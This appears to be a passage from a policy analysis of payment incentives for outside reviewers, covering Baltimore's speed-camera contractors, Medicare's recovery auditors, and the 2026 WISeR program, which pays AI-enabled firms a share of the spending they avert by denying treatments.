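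The mayor was right that the audit had limits, since a quarter of the sampled tickets fell into an uncertain category. But a larger independent sample would have addressed that better than relying on the company that had earned money from the tickets. If 70,000 tickets were wrong, the city had promised in 2012 to void or refund about 350 of them, or one in 200. Judges threw out others, but the reversal rate was probably still very low.

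### Damages for errors that nobody counted

In 2014 Maryland banned contractor fees based on the number of tickets issued or paid, though existing contracts could run for up to three more years. Each local program also had to appoint an ombudsman who could void a wrong ticket without a court hearing, according to MACo's *2014 End of Session Wrap-Up* (2014), a summary by the state's association of counties.

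Legislators also considered penalties for errors. One bill would have made the camera operator in Baltimore pay a driver $125 when a court found a ticket wrong (Maryland Department of Legislative Services, *Fiscal and Policy Note, House Bill 82*, 2014). Another proposed a $1,000 civil penalty for each wrong ticket (Maryland Department of Legislative Services, *Fiscal and Policy Note, House Bill 57*, 2014).

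Baltimore's later contract set the penalty at $20. It applies only if more than 5% of the violations the contractor submits in a calendar year are wrong for a technical reason within its control. State law requires a penalty of at least half the fine, plus any refunds the city has paid.

The $20 penalty is far below those the earlier model required, but that model assumed an overseer earning $40 a flag. A contractor with no per-ticket fee gains nothing directly from an extra flag, so even a small penalty could matter. The 5% allowance is a bigger weakness. The city counted 810,606 violations in the new program's first ten months, so about 40,500 could have been wrong at no cost to the contractor. As the law is worded, one more error would trigger damages on all the errors, or about $811,000. The contractor therefore has a strong reason to keep its error rate just under 5% but no reason to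 reduce it to 1%.

The city agreed to pay the new contractor, American Traffic Solutions, $5.4 million to run the speed cameras (Reutter, *Xerox subsidiary and Arizona firm set to operate speed camera program*, 2017). On its first day, the company sent 962 people duplicate tickets. It had added a manual review and then submitted the file twice (Associated Press, *New speed camera vendor issues $39K in duplicate tickets in Baltimore*, 2017). The city forgave those tickets.

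In December 2018, the Baltimore City Department of Audits' *Performance Audit of Automated Traffic Violation Enforcement System* found that the transportation department had kept no reports of the contractor's errors, so the city could not tell whether the contractor owed damages. The transportation department disagreed and produced a count of 24,237 errors, or about 3% of violations. The auditors replied that the department had earlier told them it kept no such records. They also said that its count included tickets already mailed, whereas the law defines errors as those in what the contractor submits for review.

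City reviewers rejected all but 11 of these errors before mailing, though *Baltimore, Maryland Speed Cams Generate 24,237 Bogus Tickets* treats them all as tickets that drivers received. The rejections suggest that the new review, with one stage by the contractor and two by the city, was catching mistakes. However, the auditors found a case in which the same officer had signed off on both of the city's reviews. The first annual calibration by an outside company also came too late for them to judge how well the cameras worked.

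Counting erroneous tickets has remained a problem. For fiscal 2025, Baltimore reported none among 577,069 tickets, while Charles County reported 1,095 among 30,136, according to the Maryland Police Training and Standards Commission's *Speed Monitoring Systems Annual Report FY 2025* (2025). The difference probably reflects how the two places count errors more than how many they make. The Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Evaluation of Speed Monitoring Systems* (2026) found that contractors typically hold the detailed records, and that one local government could not supply its data because of a dispute with its contractor. A contractor that might owe damages may therefore control the records needed to calculate them.

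### New York pays by the camera

New York City uses the same contractor, now called Verra Mobility, but pays it just over $4,000 a month for each active camera, plus fees for installing and moving cameras. Verra therefore earns nothing extra from a ticket.

The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Department of Transportation’s Speed Camera* (2024) examined 195 speeding events that Verra had rejected in late 2022 and found problems with 23, or almost 12%. Verra had wrongly rejected 12 and could not provide evidence for rejecting the other 11. Four of ten sampled events that it had labelled "no vehicle present" did have a vehicle. City staff reviewed every event that Verra accepted but none that it rejected, and Verra deleted the footage of rejected events after 45 days.

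This figure is not comparable with URS's 10.6% in Baltimore, because URS looked for tickets that should not have been issued, while New York's auditors looked for rejected events that should have led to tickets. The auditors also concluded that the city issued tickets accurately, but they describe tests such as checking calibration certificates and camera locations, not recalculating speeds from photographs as URS did.

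One would expect a contractor that loses nothing by rejecting a valid violation to make errors of this kind. But Verra also misunderstood some of the city's rules, which could explain many of the mistakes without any financial motive. URS did not examine the readings that Xerox rejected in Baltimore, so Xerox may have rejected just as many valid ones.

When governments pay contractors per camera, they need to check for overbilling, which wastes public money but does not cause anyone to be accused of speeding. New York overpaid Verra by $107,483 for cameras that it had moved or that were not working. In Montgomery County, the police did not consistently confirm that they had received all the cameras on the bill before paying it, according to the county Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Automated Traffic Enforcement Unit’s Oversight of Speed Camera Functionality* (2025).

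Cameras seem to slow drivers whether the contractor is paid per ticket or per camera. In New York, average daily tickets at each fixed camera site fell from 123 in 2014 to fewer than 10 in 2022. At nine newly installed Maryland cameras, monthly violations fell from 4,326 to 2,536 within a year, though there was no comparison group. Montgomery County was paying per ticket in 2010, and a 2015 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that its cameras had sharply reduced speeding, according to the county's Office of Legislative Oversight. When drivers slow down, a contractor loses income if it is paid per ticket but not if it is paid per camera.

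## Medicare's recovery auditors and fees returned on appeal

Baltimore's first camera contractor lost its share of a fine when a judge threw out the ticket. Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people, uses the same kind of clawback on a much larger scale and has changed the terms several times since 2005. Private firms called Recovery Audit Contractors, or recovery auditors, search claims that Medicare has already paid and earn a share of any wrong payment they correct. In the program's busiest years, that share ranged from 9% to 12.5% depending on the firm, according to Maggie Shi's economic study *Monitoring for Waste* (2023).

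Medicare's ordinary contractors process claims and check them for mistakes, but they have traditionally received a fixed annual budget, according to the Congressional Research Service. They handle more than 1.1 billion claims a year and must pay a claim within 30 days if nothing looks wrong with it. Staff examine less than 0.3% of claims by hand across all of Medicare's auditing programs, according to *Recovery Auditing in Medicare Fee-For-Service for Fiscal Year 2016*, a report by CMS, the agency that runs Medicare.

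MedPAC's *Medicare payment operations and their role in identifying improper payments* (2026), from a commission that advises Congress, reports an estimated $28.8 billion in wrong payments for fiscal 2025, or 6.6% of what traditional Medicare spent. Missing or insufficient paperwork accounted for 68% of them. A payment therefore often counts as wrong because a hospital could not document the care, even though the patient may have needed it.

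### From an algorithm to a demand for repayment

Each firm runs its own algorithm over Medicare's claims. In 95% of audits of hospital stays, a nurse or medical coder working for the firm then requests the patient's records and decides whether Medicare paid the right amount. In 2011 these reviewers found nothing wrong in 57% of cases, an overpayment in 37% and an underpayment in 6%, according to Shi.

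So the firms dropped more than half of their own software's flags, even though they earned nothing by doing so. The remaining flags may still have been wrong, but this review looks very different from Baltimore's nine-second approvals. A recovery auditor has to explain each denial in writing and may have to defend it for years. But a hospital has to gather and send the records even if the reviewer finds nothing.

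The firms also earn a fee when they find that Medicare paid too little, which gives them some reason to look for errors in both directions. In fiscal 2016 they collected $404.5 million in overpayments and returned $69.5 million in underpayments.

A hospital that disagrees with a denial can appeal up to five times. The contractor that processes the region's claims decides the first appeal, and a separate contractor decides the second. The third goes to an administrative law judge, who can hold a hearing. The fourth goes to a review council within the health department, and the fifth goes to a federal court.

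### Repairing the clawback

Medicare tested recovery auditing from 2005 to 2008, starting in California, Florida and New York. An auditing firm had to return its fee if it lost the first appeal, but it kept the fee if it lost only at a later appeal, even though Medicare then had to repay the hospital. The firm therefore had little financial reason to care whether a judge would uphold its denial.

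The Congressional Research Service reports that the pilot returned $693.6 million to Medicare and cost about 20 cents for each dollar collected. In December 2006, a month after a favourable interim report but before the final results, Congress made the program permanent and required Medicare to pay the auditors by contingency fee. Critics objected that such fees encouraged firms to audit and deny claims aggressively.

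The permanent program required firms to return their fee if they lost at any level of appeal, while the pilot had required this only at some levels. CMS also began approving each audit topic before a firm could review claims on it widely. Every firm had to employ a full-time medical director, which the pilot had not required.

A much bigger dispute arose despite these changes. Medicare pays a hospital a fixed amount for most inpatient stays, based mainly on the diagnosis, so a one-day stay can be very profitable. In 2011 Medicare let the auditors challenge stays on the basis that the patient had not needed to be admitted. Between 2010 and 2012, the number of audits rose by 537%, and the amount auditors reclaimed from hospitals rose from $229 million to $3.15 billion.

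Hospitals responded with lawsuits and mass appeals. Appeals reaching judges rose 500% between 2011 and 2013, and about 800,000 were waiting by mid-2014, according to the appendix to Shi's study. Medicare paused nearly all of the audits that year. It also offered hospitals 68% of the value of each disputed claim if they dropped all their appeals. Hospitals dropped almost 350,000 appeals for $1.5 billion, so nobody ruled on whether those denials were right.

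CMS next changed its limit on the number of records a firm could request from a hospital in 45 days. From 2016 it based the limit on the hospital's past denials, so that hospitals with few denials would get fewer requests. This targeting is sensible, but it could reward a firm for denying too many claims unless CMS excludes denials later overturned on appeal. Firms also had to finish reviews in 30 days instead of 60, then wait another 30 days before Medicare adjusted the payment. During that wait, the hospital could send more evidence and argue its case without filing an appeal.

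Under CMS's current *Statement of Work*, a firm receives no fee until the first two levels of appeal are over or the hospital has missed a deadline to appeal. Under the 2016 deadlines, those two levels could take 420 days even if the hospital and the two contractors deciding its appeals met every deadline. A firm with many disputed denials therefore waits longer for its money. If the firm later loses before a judge, CMS subtracts the fee from its next invoice.

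Any use of AI needs CMS's approval. Software alone can deny a claim only when the error is certain and, with few exceptions, a written rule covers it. Otherwise, a qualified person must read the records.

### Paying for accuracy

The current contract also changes the fee according to how accurate the firm is and how recent the claims are.

| What the firm does | Addition to its fee | Largest possible addition |
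|---|---|---|
| Scores above 95% in independent accuracy checks | 0.2 points for each point above 95% | 1 point |
| Wins more than 90% of first-level appeals | 0.1 points for each point above 90% | 1 point |
| Reviews a claim within a year of payment | 1 point | 1 point |
| Reviews a claim within six months of payment | 1.5 points instead | 1.5 points |

The accuracy checks come close to the independent review required in the earlier model. Each month, a separate contractor examines a random sample of the claims in which a firm says it found a wrong payment. The contractor can find the firm's mistakes even if the hospital never appealed.

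Suppose a firm with a 15% fee recovers $100 million from claims of equal size, and 5% of its findings are wrong. If it dropped about $1 million of the wrong findings, its accuracy would rise to 96%. It would lose at most $156,000 in fees but earn an extra $198,000 from the higher rate on the remaining $99 million. Withdrawing errors is therefore profitable as long as finding them costs less than about $42,000. In the earlier model, doing so was never profitable under clawback alone.

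The bonus has two weaknesses. A firm that improves from 90% to 94% accuracy earns no bonus, so below the target the pressure has to come from CMS, which can cut the firm's record requests, withdraw its approval for a topic or end the contract. The contract also rewards speed more than accuracy, adding up to 1.5 points for reviewing recent claims but only one for perfect accuracy. CMS reasons that hospitals learn more from a denial of a recent claim, but a firm may put its effort into earning the larger bonus.

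### Why overturn rates differ by level

Under the contract's 90% target, a firm should lose no more than one in ten first-level appeals. This is a poor measure of how often the firm is wrong. The invented figures below show what can happen to 1,000 denials.

| Who decides | Denials appealed | Denials reversed | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims contractor | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| Separate contractor | 100 | 20 | 20% |
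| Judge | 50 | 25 | 50% |

A hospital association could truthfully report that hospitals win half their cases before a judge, and the firm could truthfully reply that appeals reverse only 6.5% of its denials, but neither figure is the firm's error rate. If all 65 reversals were correct and 90 of the firm's 1,000 denials were wrong, appeals would have reversed 72% of the wrong denials. If 300 were wrong, the same 65 reversals would be only 22% of them.

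Overturn rates can rise at later levels partly because hospitals choose which cases to pursue. Going to a judge takes time and money, so they have reason to drop weak cases and continue with strong or expensive ones. The evidence can also differ, since a judge may hear from the hospital's witnesses while nobody speaks for the auditor. CMS now requires audit firms to participate as full parties, who can question witnesses, in at least half of the cases that reach a judge, and to submit written arguments in at least half of the rest.

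Random checks of the auditors' decisions don't depend on who chooses to appeal. CMS reports that every firm scored at least 91% for accuracy on these checks in fiscal 2016. A 9% error rate would mean about 34,000 errors among the 380,229 claims corrected that year, though the true number may have been much lower. But the checkers work for CMS and follow its reading of the rules. If CMS has misread a rule, they will count a denial as accurate even though a judge would reverse it.

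Judges' decisions don't affect the bonus, although a firm must still return its fee if it loses before a judge. There is a reasonable case for excluding these decisions. CMS says that hearings help it identify policies that need clarifying, which suggests that some reversals result from unclear rules rather than careless auditing. Judges may also rule long after the audit, while CMS recalculates the bonus every three months. But judges are more independent of Medicare's contractors than anyone who decides the first two appeals, and the bonus never reflects their view of the rules.

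### What more auditing saved

None of this shows whether the audits were worth having. The best evidence comes from Shi's 2024 study in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, which compared hospitals across the borders between regions that Medicare had assigned to different firms. Simply comparing heavily audited hospitals with lightly audited ones would be misleading, because the firms choose hospitals where they expect to find mistakes.

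In 2011 the firms in the Northeast and West audited more than 3% of admissions at the average hospital, while the firm in the South audited 1.4%. Nearby hospitals could therefore be audited at very different rates. One Oklahoma hospital had an audit rate of 1.4%, while its neighbours across the Kansas border averaged 5.4%.

Shi compared 510 hospitals within 100 miles of a border with their neighbours on the other side, before and after the 2011 expansion. Because a hospital's own behaviour could still affect how often it was audited, Shi used the audit rate at other hospitals in the same state to isolate how aggressive the auditing firm was. Admissions at the more heavily and less heavily audited hospitals had followed similar trends before 2011.

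A hospital's Medicare admissions were 1.9% lower by 2012 for each additional percentage point of its admissions that a firm audited in 2011. Stays of two days or less fell by 4.6% while longer stays barely changed, as one would expect if hospitals were cutting the admissions that Medicare had criticised.

The table shows what that additional percentage point of auditing was worth per hospital by 2015. The estimates depend on whether Medicare kept the money it reclaimed or gave back 68% of it, as in the settlement.

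| | If Medicare gave back 68% | If Medicare kept everything |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the government | $88,000 | $88,000 |
| Money reclaimed from past claims | $232,000 | $721,000 |
| Total savings | $2.08 million | $2.57 million |
| Savings per dollar spent | $24 | $29 |
| Share of savings from deterrence | 89% | 72% |

Most of the savings came from admissions that hospitals no longer made. Medicare judged the program only by the money it recovered, so it greatly underestimated the benefit. Shi estimates national savings of about $9 billion between 2011 and 2015, but this extrapolation requires strong assumptions about hospitals far from the borders.

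The effect on total admissions is also less certain in later years. The estimates for 2014 and 2015 are similar in size to the earlier ones but are not statistically significant, and neither is the five-year average. The evidence that short stays fell is stronger.

The firms earned nothing from this deterrence. Their fee depended on recoveries, and a hospital that stopped making doubtful admissions left them less to recover. (The AI reviewers that Medicare began using in 2026 earn a share of the spending they avert.)

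Shi compares more auditing with less, but every auditor in the study worked for a contingency fee, so the results cannot show that auditors on a fixed budget would have done worse. The fee probably helped the program grow quickly, because the firms received no separate administrative funding and paid for reviewers out of what they recovered. An agency with a fixed budget would have had to secure funding for that growth in advance.

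### What happened to the patients

Shi tested whether the audits saved money by keeping sick people out of hospital, using a 2013 rule that barred auditors from challenging the need for a stay if the patient's time in hospital crossed two midnights. The clock started when the patient reached the emergency department. Someone who arrived at 11:30 p.m. would cross the second midnight after 24.5 hours, while someone arriving an hour later would need 47.5 hours. The stays of two similar patients could therefore have very different risks of being audited.

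Shi examined Medicare patients who arrived at Florida emergency departments between 9 p.m. and 3 a.m. After the rule took effect, hospitals became 0.7 percentage points less likely to admit those who came after midnight, compared with those who came before. The share who returned to any Florida hospital within 30 days did not measurably change.

That average could miss harm to a fair number of the affected patients, because the margin of error on return visits is roughly 0.4 percentage points, more than half the size of the fall in admissions. The result for patients of middling severity, for whom the decision to admit is the closest call, is more convincing. Their admissions fell by about five percentage points, or a quarter, and Shi still found no significant rise in return visits.

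The Florida records do not include deaths after discharge. A separate analysis of Medicare claims found no change in deaths within 30 days, but Shi treats this result as only suggestive because the claims do not reliably identify emergency visits. The main test also covers only emergencies, but hospitals facing more audits also cut planned admissions. Shi argues that harm should have been easier to find among emergency patients because they tend to be sicker.

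The hospitals' response helps explain the result. The fall in admissions matched a rise in "observation", in which a patient stays at the hospital for tests and monitoring but counts as an outpatient. Hospitals did not send more patients home. Shi notes that patients often cannot tell the difference between observation and admission, and that the two probably cost a hospital about the same. Medicare, however, pays two to three times as much for an inpatient stay.

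Many of these patients may therefore have received similar care in a lower-paid billing category. This is reassuring about their health, but when a hospital provides the same care for less money, Medicare saves what the hospital loses, and society saves very little. Shi's main estimates are also based on inpatient payments, so Medicare's net savings may be somewhat smaller once its payments for observation are included.

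### What the hospitals paid

Hospitals complained that the audits were too aggressive and created too much paperwork. In a 2012 survey by the American Hospital Association, 76% said the program had increased their administrative burden. In a later survey, 11% reported spending more than $100,000 managing it. The association was suing Medicare over the audits at the time, so it had an interest in high figures.

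Hospitals' cost reports to Medicare support part of the complaint. Shi found that hospitals' administrative costs rose by 1.5% in 2011 for each additional percentage point of auditing. Over the whole period, hospitals spent between $178 and $218 for every $1,000 that Medicare saved, or about $5 for each dollar the government spent on the audits. Counting both sides' costs, each dollar spent saved Medicare between $4 and $5. That is still a good return for Medicare, but far below the $24 saved per dollar when only the government's costs are counted.

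The increase in costs lasted only about a year, even though the audits continued. If answering record requests had been the main expense, costs should have stayed high. Shi thinks much of the money went into one-off investments, including software that checks whether an admission meets Medicare's rules. More heavily audited hospitals were more likely to install or upgrade such software in 2012, and in Florida the hospitals that already had it accounted for most of the response to the two-midnight rule. So some of the spending at least brought hospitals' decisions closer to Medicare's rules, and may have improved them.

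The study measures admissions, costs and return visits, but not how many of the auditors' findings were mistaken, so it does not resolve the complaint about wrong denials. Threatening to deny claims could deter wasteful admissions even if many of the denials were wrong, and the hospitals that lost those payments would have a legitimate grievance. Firms also audited small and rural hospitals more often than others in the same region. These hospitals may find a long appeal harder to afford, though Shi found no sign that heavier auditing led hospitals to close.

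The program is now much smaller. CMS sets narrow audit topics, such as how providers bill for drugs in multidose vials, and in fiscal 2024 the auditors identified $227.8 million in savings, according to MedPAC. That is less than 1% of the wrong payments estimated for the following year. If Shi's estimates are right, Medicare gave up a valuable deterrent when it cut back the audits. Some of the benefit may have lasted, because hospitals still had about 2% fewer short stays in 2015 for each additional point of auditing in 2011.

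## Medicare's AI reviewers paid a share of averted spending

In January 2026, Medicare began using six technology firms to review certain treatments before patients receive them. The firms may use AI, and they earn a share of what Medicare would have spent on the treatments they refuse. A wrong denial can leave a patient untreated, whereas a recovery auditor's wrong denial comes after the treatment and loses the hospital money.

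CMS calls the program WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). It covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and CMS plans to run it through 2031. Private insurers routinely require prior authorization, which means doctors must get approval before treating a patient. Traditional Medicare has rarely required it, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026).

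### From a request to a denial

For the first year, CMS chose non-emergency treatments that already had published coverage rules and that it considered prone to fraud or overuse. The list includes steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators, fusion of neck bones, repairs to fractured vertebrae and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. In some states it also includes skin substitutes for chronic wounds. CMS had planned to include deep brain stimulation but postponed it because Medicare currently classes it as inpatient-only, according to Parsons Behle & Latimer's *In 2026, Medicare Gets WISeR About Dealing with Waste, Fraud and Abuse*.

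Each firm covers one state. BHM Healthcare Solutions' *Industry Watch Alert* lists them as Cohere Health, Genzeon, Humata Health, Innovaccer, Virtix Health and Zyter.

CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) allows a firm's software to approve a request by itself but requires a clinician with relevant expertise to review every denial. In Michigan, by contrast, software could accuse people of fraud without anyone looking at the file. The firm normally has three days to decide, or two if waiting would endanger the patient. After a denial, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with one of the firm's clinicians.

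Doctors can also skip the request and treat the patient. Medicare then holds the claim until the firm decides whether Medicare should pay. The firm asks for the medical records, and the doctor has 45 days to send them.

Medicare's appeals apply only to claims, so nobody can appeal a denied request directly. The doctor first has to provide the treatment, submit a claim and wait for Medicare to reject it. The doctor must also warn the patient in writing before the treatment that Medicare is not expected to pay. Somebody therefore has to risk the full cost of the treatment before an appeal can begin, whereas a hospital fighting a recovery auditor had already been paid.

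### What a firm earns from one denial

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out the payment in four steps. The example below uses an invented figure of $1,000 for Medicare's spending on a treatment. The 3% discount is a figure CMS once used as an illustration, but the 25% rate and the quality adjustments are real.

| Step | How CMS calculates it | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Regional benchmark | Average Medicare spending per visit involving the treatment, from the past year's paid claims in the state | $1,000 |
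| Discount | Subtract the share of claims for the treatment that Medicare denied as medically unnecessary in 2025 (3% here) | $970 |
| Payment rate | Take 25% | $242.50 |
| Quality adjustment | Multiply by 100%, 95% or 90%, depending on the firm's quality score | $242.50, $230.38 or $218.25 |

The discount excludes savings that Medicare would have made without the firms. If a doctor treats first and bills later, CMS uses the amount on the actual claim instead of the benchmark. In both cases, the firm earns nothing for an approval.

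A 25% share is twice the highest rate that recovery auditors earned in their program's busiest years. It also pays reviewers much more for some denials than for others. Denying a $20,000 implant would earn $4,850 on the same assumptions, but checking the paperwork for an implant is unlikely to cost 20 times as much as checking it for an injection.

CMS's measure of averted spending can overstate Medicare's savings. A patient who is refused an injection may get surgery or painkillers instead, and the formula does not subtract what Medicare spends on those. It also leaves out treatments that doctors stop requesting because they expect a denial, so the firms, like the recovery auditors, earn nothing from deterrence.

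CMS pays a firm only once for the same patient, provider and treatment within 120 days. It pays nothing if the firm approves a resubmitted request within that time, or if an appeal over the claim succeeds. If the appeal succeeds after CMS has paid, the firm has to return the money. CMS settles each quarter's payments at least 120 days after the quarter ends, though it may advance half of the expected amount.

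The limit of one payment does not cover every resubmission. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a short public summary, describes one payment per patient for a given treatment, however many times the doctor resubmits. Under the fuller guide, a request made more than 120 days after the first decision counts as new, so denying it can earn a second payment. If the firm approves the later request instead, the guide's conditions appear to let it keep the payment for the first denial, even though the patient turned out to qualify.

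A firm can also deny a request because of a technical error or missing documents, and the payment conditions do not separate these denials from medical ones. The firm earns nothing if the doctor sends the missing documents within 120 days and the firm approves the request, but if the doctor gives up, it earns as much as it would for refusing a useless operation.

### Which wrong denials the safeguards would catch

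CMS argues that the program discourages bad denials in several ways. Most of them depend on somebody objecting.

| Safeguard | What it can catch | Would it catch a wrong denial that nobody contests? |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician's review before a denial | Mistakes by the software | Yes, if the clinician notices |
| Resubmission and a call with a clinician | Missing records and misunderstandings | No |
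| Appeal and clawback | Wrong denials where the patient got the treatment anyway | No |
| One payment per 120 days | Repeated payment for the same denial | No |
| CMS audits | Wrong denials among the cases that CMS checks | Yes, if CMS checks that case |

The clinician's review could prevent the most harm because it covers every denial, but the clinician works for the firm that earns money from the denial. A required human review protects people only if the reviewer has the time and the willingness to disagree. In Baltimore, a police officer approved every speeding ticket, at about nine seconds each.

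Resubmission is much easier than an appeal and probably corrects far more errors. However, the firm that issued the denial also decides the resubmission, and it gives up its payment if it reverses the denial. As in the earlier model, clawback alone never makes a reversal profitable.

The audits are therefore the only independent check on uncontested denials. Their results count toward the firm's quality score, which also covers timeliness and can reduce its pay by at most 10%. The payment conditions do not exclude a denial that an audit has found to be wrong, so the firm may still earn most of its fee for that case. CMS's summary of the safeguards does not mention reopening the patient's request after such a finding.

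A rough calculation shows how these rules work together. Suppose a careful firm correctly denies 700 requests and earns $242.50 for each, or $169,750 in total. A careless firm denies the same 700 requests plus 300 that met Medicare's rules. Of those 300, doctors resubmit 150, which the firm approves, and two more patients get the treatment anyway and win on appeal. The careless firm is paid for the remaining 848 denials, of which 148 are wrong. Even with the lowest quality score, it earns $185,076, or $15,326 more than the careful firm.

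The careless firm also has to pay for 300 extra clinician reviews and 150 resubmissions. If these cost more than about $34 each, carelessness loses money. This supports CMS's argument that making firms pay for resubmissions encourages them to decide correctly the first time. For a $20,000 implant, though, each review or resubmission would have to cost more than about $680 to cancel the gain, so the safeguards are weakest for the most expensive treatments. These figures assume that about half the wrong denials get reversed, a much higher rate than appeals achieved in Michigan.

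CMS has stronger penalties than the quality score. It can withhold payments, demand a plan to fix problems or remove a firm from the program. Removal is a credible threat because many firms want the work. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, reports that 66 companies applied to take part. Removal could cost a firm years of income, but CMS would first have to learn about the wrong denials.

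A firm must exempt doctors from review if they have made at least 10 requests and had at least 90% of them approved, and it may set a lower threshold. Virtix Health's is 80%, according to its *WISeR Model* page. This is weak evidence against the idea that the firms try to deny as much as possible, since Virtix gives up any income from denying those doctors' requests. But it also saves the cost of reviewing them, and on a $1,000 treatment with a 20% denial rate, each request would bring in less than $50 on average.

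### The first three months

EFF sued CMS in March 2026 for records about the program and began publishing them in September. A status report in the first batch mentions a request that had gone unanswered for 83 days. Two firms together denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix denied more than it approved, according to EFF.

A second batch, published in October, contains letters CMS sent to four of the six firms between January and March. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes the problems CMS raised and the replies from two of the firms.

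| Firm and state | What CMS complained about | The firm's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had fixed most of the causes |
| Zyter, Arizona | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients | Blamed technical problems and a late start, and said it was meeting deadlines by February 28 |
| Virtix, Washington | Blank or incomplete decision letters, and "denial patterns that raise questions" | None in the released records |
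| Innovaccer, Ohio | Online portal still not working by February 5, a deadline that CMS had already extended by a month | None in the released records |

CMS threatened to withhold Innovaccer's payments if it missed the deadlines for a plan to fix its problems. EFF reports that CMS required such a plan from Virtix too. So the agency noticed serious failures within weeks, much faster than officials reacted in Michigan or Baltimore.

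In April, the Washington State Hospital Association surveyed 16 hospitals. They reported that approval alone now took four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two, and that they had hired staff to handle the paperwork. The sample is small, and hospitals have a reason to complain because they lose income when Medicare refuses a treatment. But the state's doctors described similar problems. The state medical association, WSMA (2026), reported that some practices could not get paid even for treatments with a valid approval.

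In a feedback survey, doctors in Ohio described patients "crying in pain" while they waited. One said three patients had cried at the bedside because they had no answer about a procedure to repair their fractured vertebrae. These accounts strongly suggest that the delays caused harm, but they do not show how many patients were affected.

A high denial rate does not show how many denials were wrong. If most requests in Washington failed to meet Medicare's rules or lacked the necessary records, Virtix could have been right to deny more than half of them. Only an independent check of a random sample could show how many denials were mistaken. CMS planned similar audits, but by June it had not released comprehensive data on the program, according to a letter from members of Congress published by the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026).

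### How much of the harm came from the payment

Most of the early problems would probably have happened under a flat fee too. CMS launched the program about six months after announcing it, and doctors and one of the firms had warned that this was too soon. A firm earns nothing from a request until it makes a decision, and slow decisions lower its quality score, so the backlogs did not obviously benefit anyone. The payment may have contributed indirectly, since firms cover their own costs and profit from hiring fewer reviewers.

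Ohio provides the clearest evidence that the rushed start did damage. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software was not ready and that it would approve every request until it was. A firm trying to maximise its income from denials would not do this. Yet in March, doctors in Ohio were still complaining of long waits, and one reported waiting more than a month and a half for a tracking number. Medicare's claims system has to generate that number for every request, which CMS warns can take 24 to 36 hours.

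The firms' denial rates also seem to have differed widely. Under the same payment rule, one firm planned to approve everything while another refused more requests than it approved. Differences in software, staff or the treatments that local doctors request must therefore matter a good deal.

Some of the failures are more worrying given the payment rule. A doctor who receives a blank letter does not know what to correct in a new request. The 120 days also run from the date of the decision, so a doctor whose letter arrives late has less time to resubmit before the firm's payment is safe. In the earlier model, vague notices raise an overseer's income by lowering the chance of a reversal. The released letters contain no evidence that Virtix or Zyter caused these failures on purpose, but a bad letter harms the firm less than it harms the patient, who loses care.

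CMS could test the effect of the payment more directly with data it already has. If money influences decisions, firms would wrongly deny expensive treatments more often than cheap ones of similar medical difficulty. Independent reviewers could check a random sample of decisions for that pattern. CMS could also pay one or two firms a flat fee and compare their decisions with those of the other firms. The program currently introduces advance approval, AI and the new payment together in every participating state, so a comparison with other states can measure only their combined effect.

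### Fewer injections and implants

The first study of the program, *Changes in Service Use Following the Introduction of AI-Enabled Prior Authorization in Medicare*, appeared in the medical journal JAMA in October 2026. Neprash and Barnett used electronic health records to compare the six states with the rest of the country during the program's first six months. They looked separately at steroid injections, the other treatments under review, and treatments CMS had planned to include but never did. The last group served as a check, because a general fall in medical care in the six states should have reduced those treatments too.

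Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, gives the raw changes.

| Treatments | Six states in the program | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Epidural steroid injections | −7% | +14% |
| Other treatments under review | −22% | −4% |
| Treatments planned but never included | −2% | +5% |

Neprash and Barnett estimate that the program reduced steroid injections by about 15% and the other reviewed treatments by about 20%, relative to elsewhere. The third group also fell, but the change was not statistically significant. A general slowdown in the six states might therefore explain a little of the fall in reviewed treatments, but probably not most of it.

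Levin-Scherz says the records also include patients who are not in Medicare. If so, the effect on the patients subject to review may be larger than the estimates. For example, if those patients received half the injections and nobody else's treatment changed, a 15% fall overall would mean a 30% fall among them.

However, the study only counts procedures, so it does not show that the program cut waste. A patient who avoided a useless injection looks the same in the data as one who needed an injection and did not get it. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* makes the same point about the work of the university's own researcher.

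Denials are also only one possible cause of the fall. Some doctors may have stopped requesting treatments they expected the firms to refuse, while others may have been waiting for an answer. Use dropped as soon as the program began, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026), and the effect then weakened between the first quarter and the second. This weakening would be expected if part of the early drop came from backlogs that the firms later cleared, or if doctors learned which records to send. A lasting reduction in waste should not fade this way, though six months is too short to tell.

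Shi's study of the recovery auditors also checked whether patients returned to hospital or died. A similar study of WISeR could check whether patients whose doctors received a denial later had surgery, started taking stronger painkillers or went to an emergency department. CMS suggested measures like these when it designed the program.

### The case for the program and the case against it

CMS notes that doctors in traditional Medicare earn more when they treat more, and cites a MedPAC estimate that Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion in 2022 on care with little or no benefit. Such care can also hurt people, since an unnecessary operation can cause bleeding or infection. On this view, the firms' incentive to refuse treatment balances the doctors' incentive to provide it. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* also says that the program leaves Medicare's coverage rules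 unchanged and that patients keep their appeal rights.

There is decent evidence that advance approval can save money. After Medicare introduced it for a few outpatient procedures, such as eyelid surgery and vein treatment, half-yearly spending on them fell from $51 million in late 2019 to $35 million in late 2023. An evaluation of advance approval for repeated non-emergency ambulance trips found no rise in deaths, hospital stays or emergency visits.

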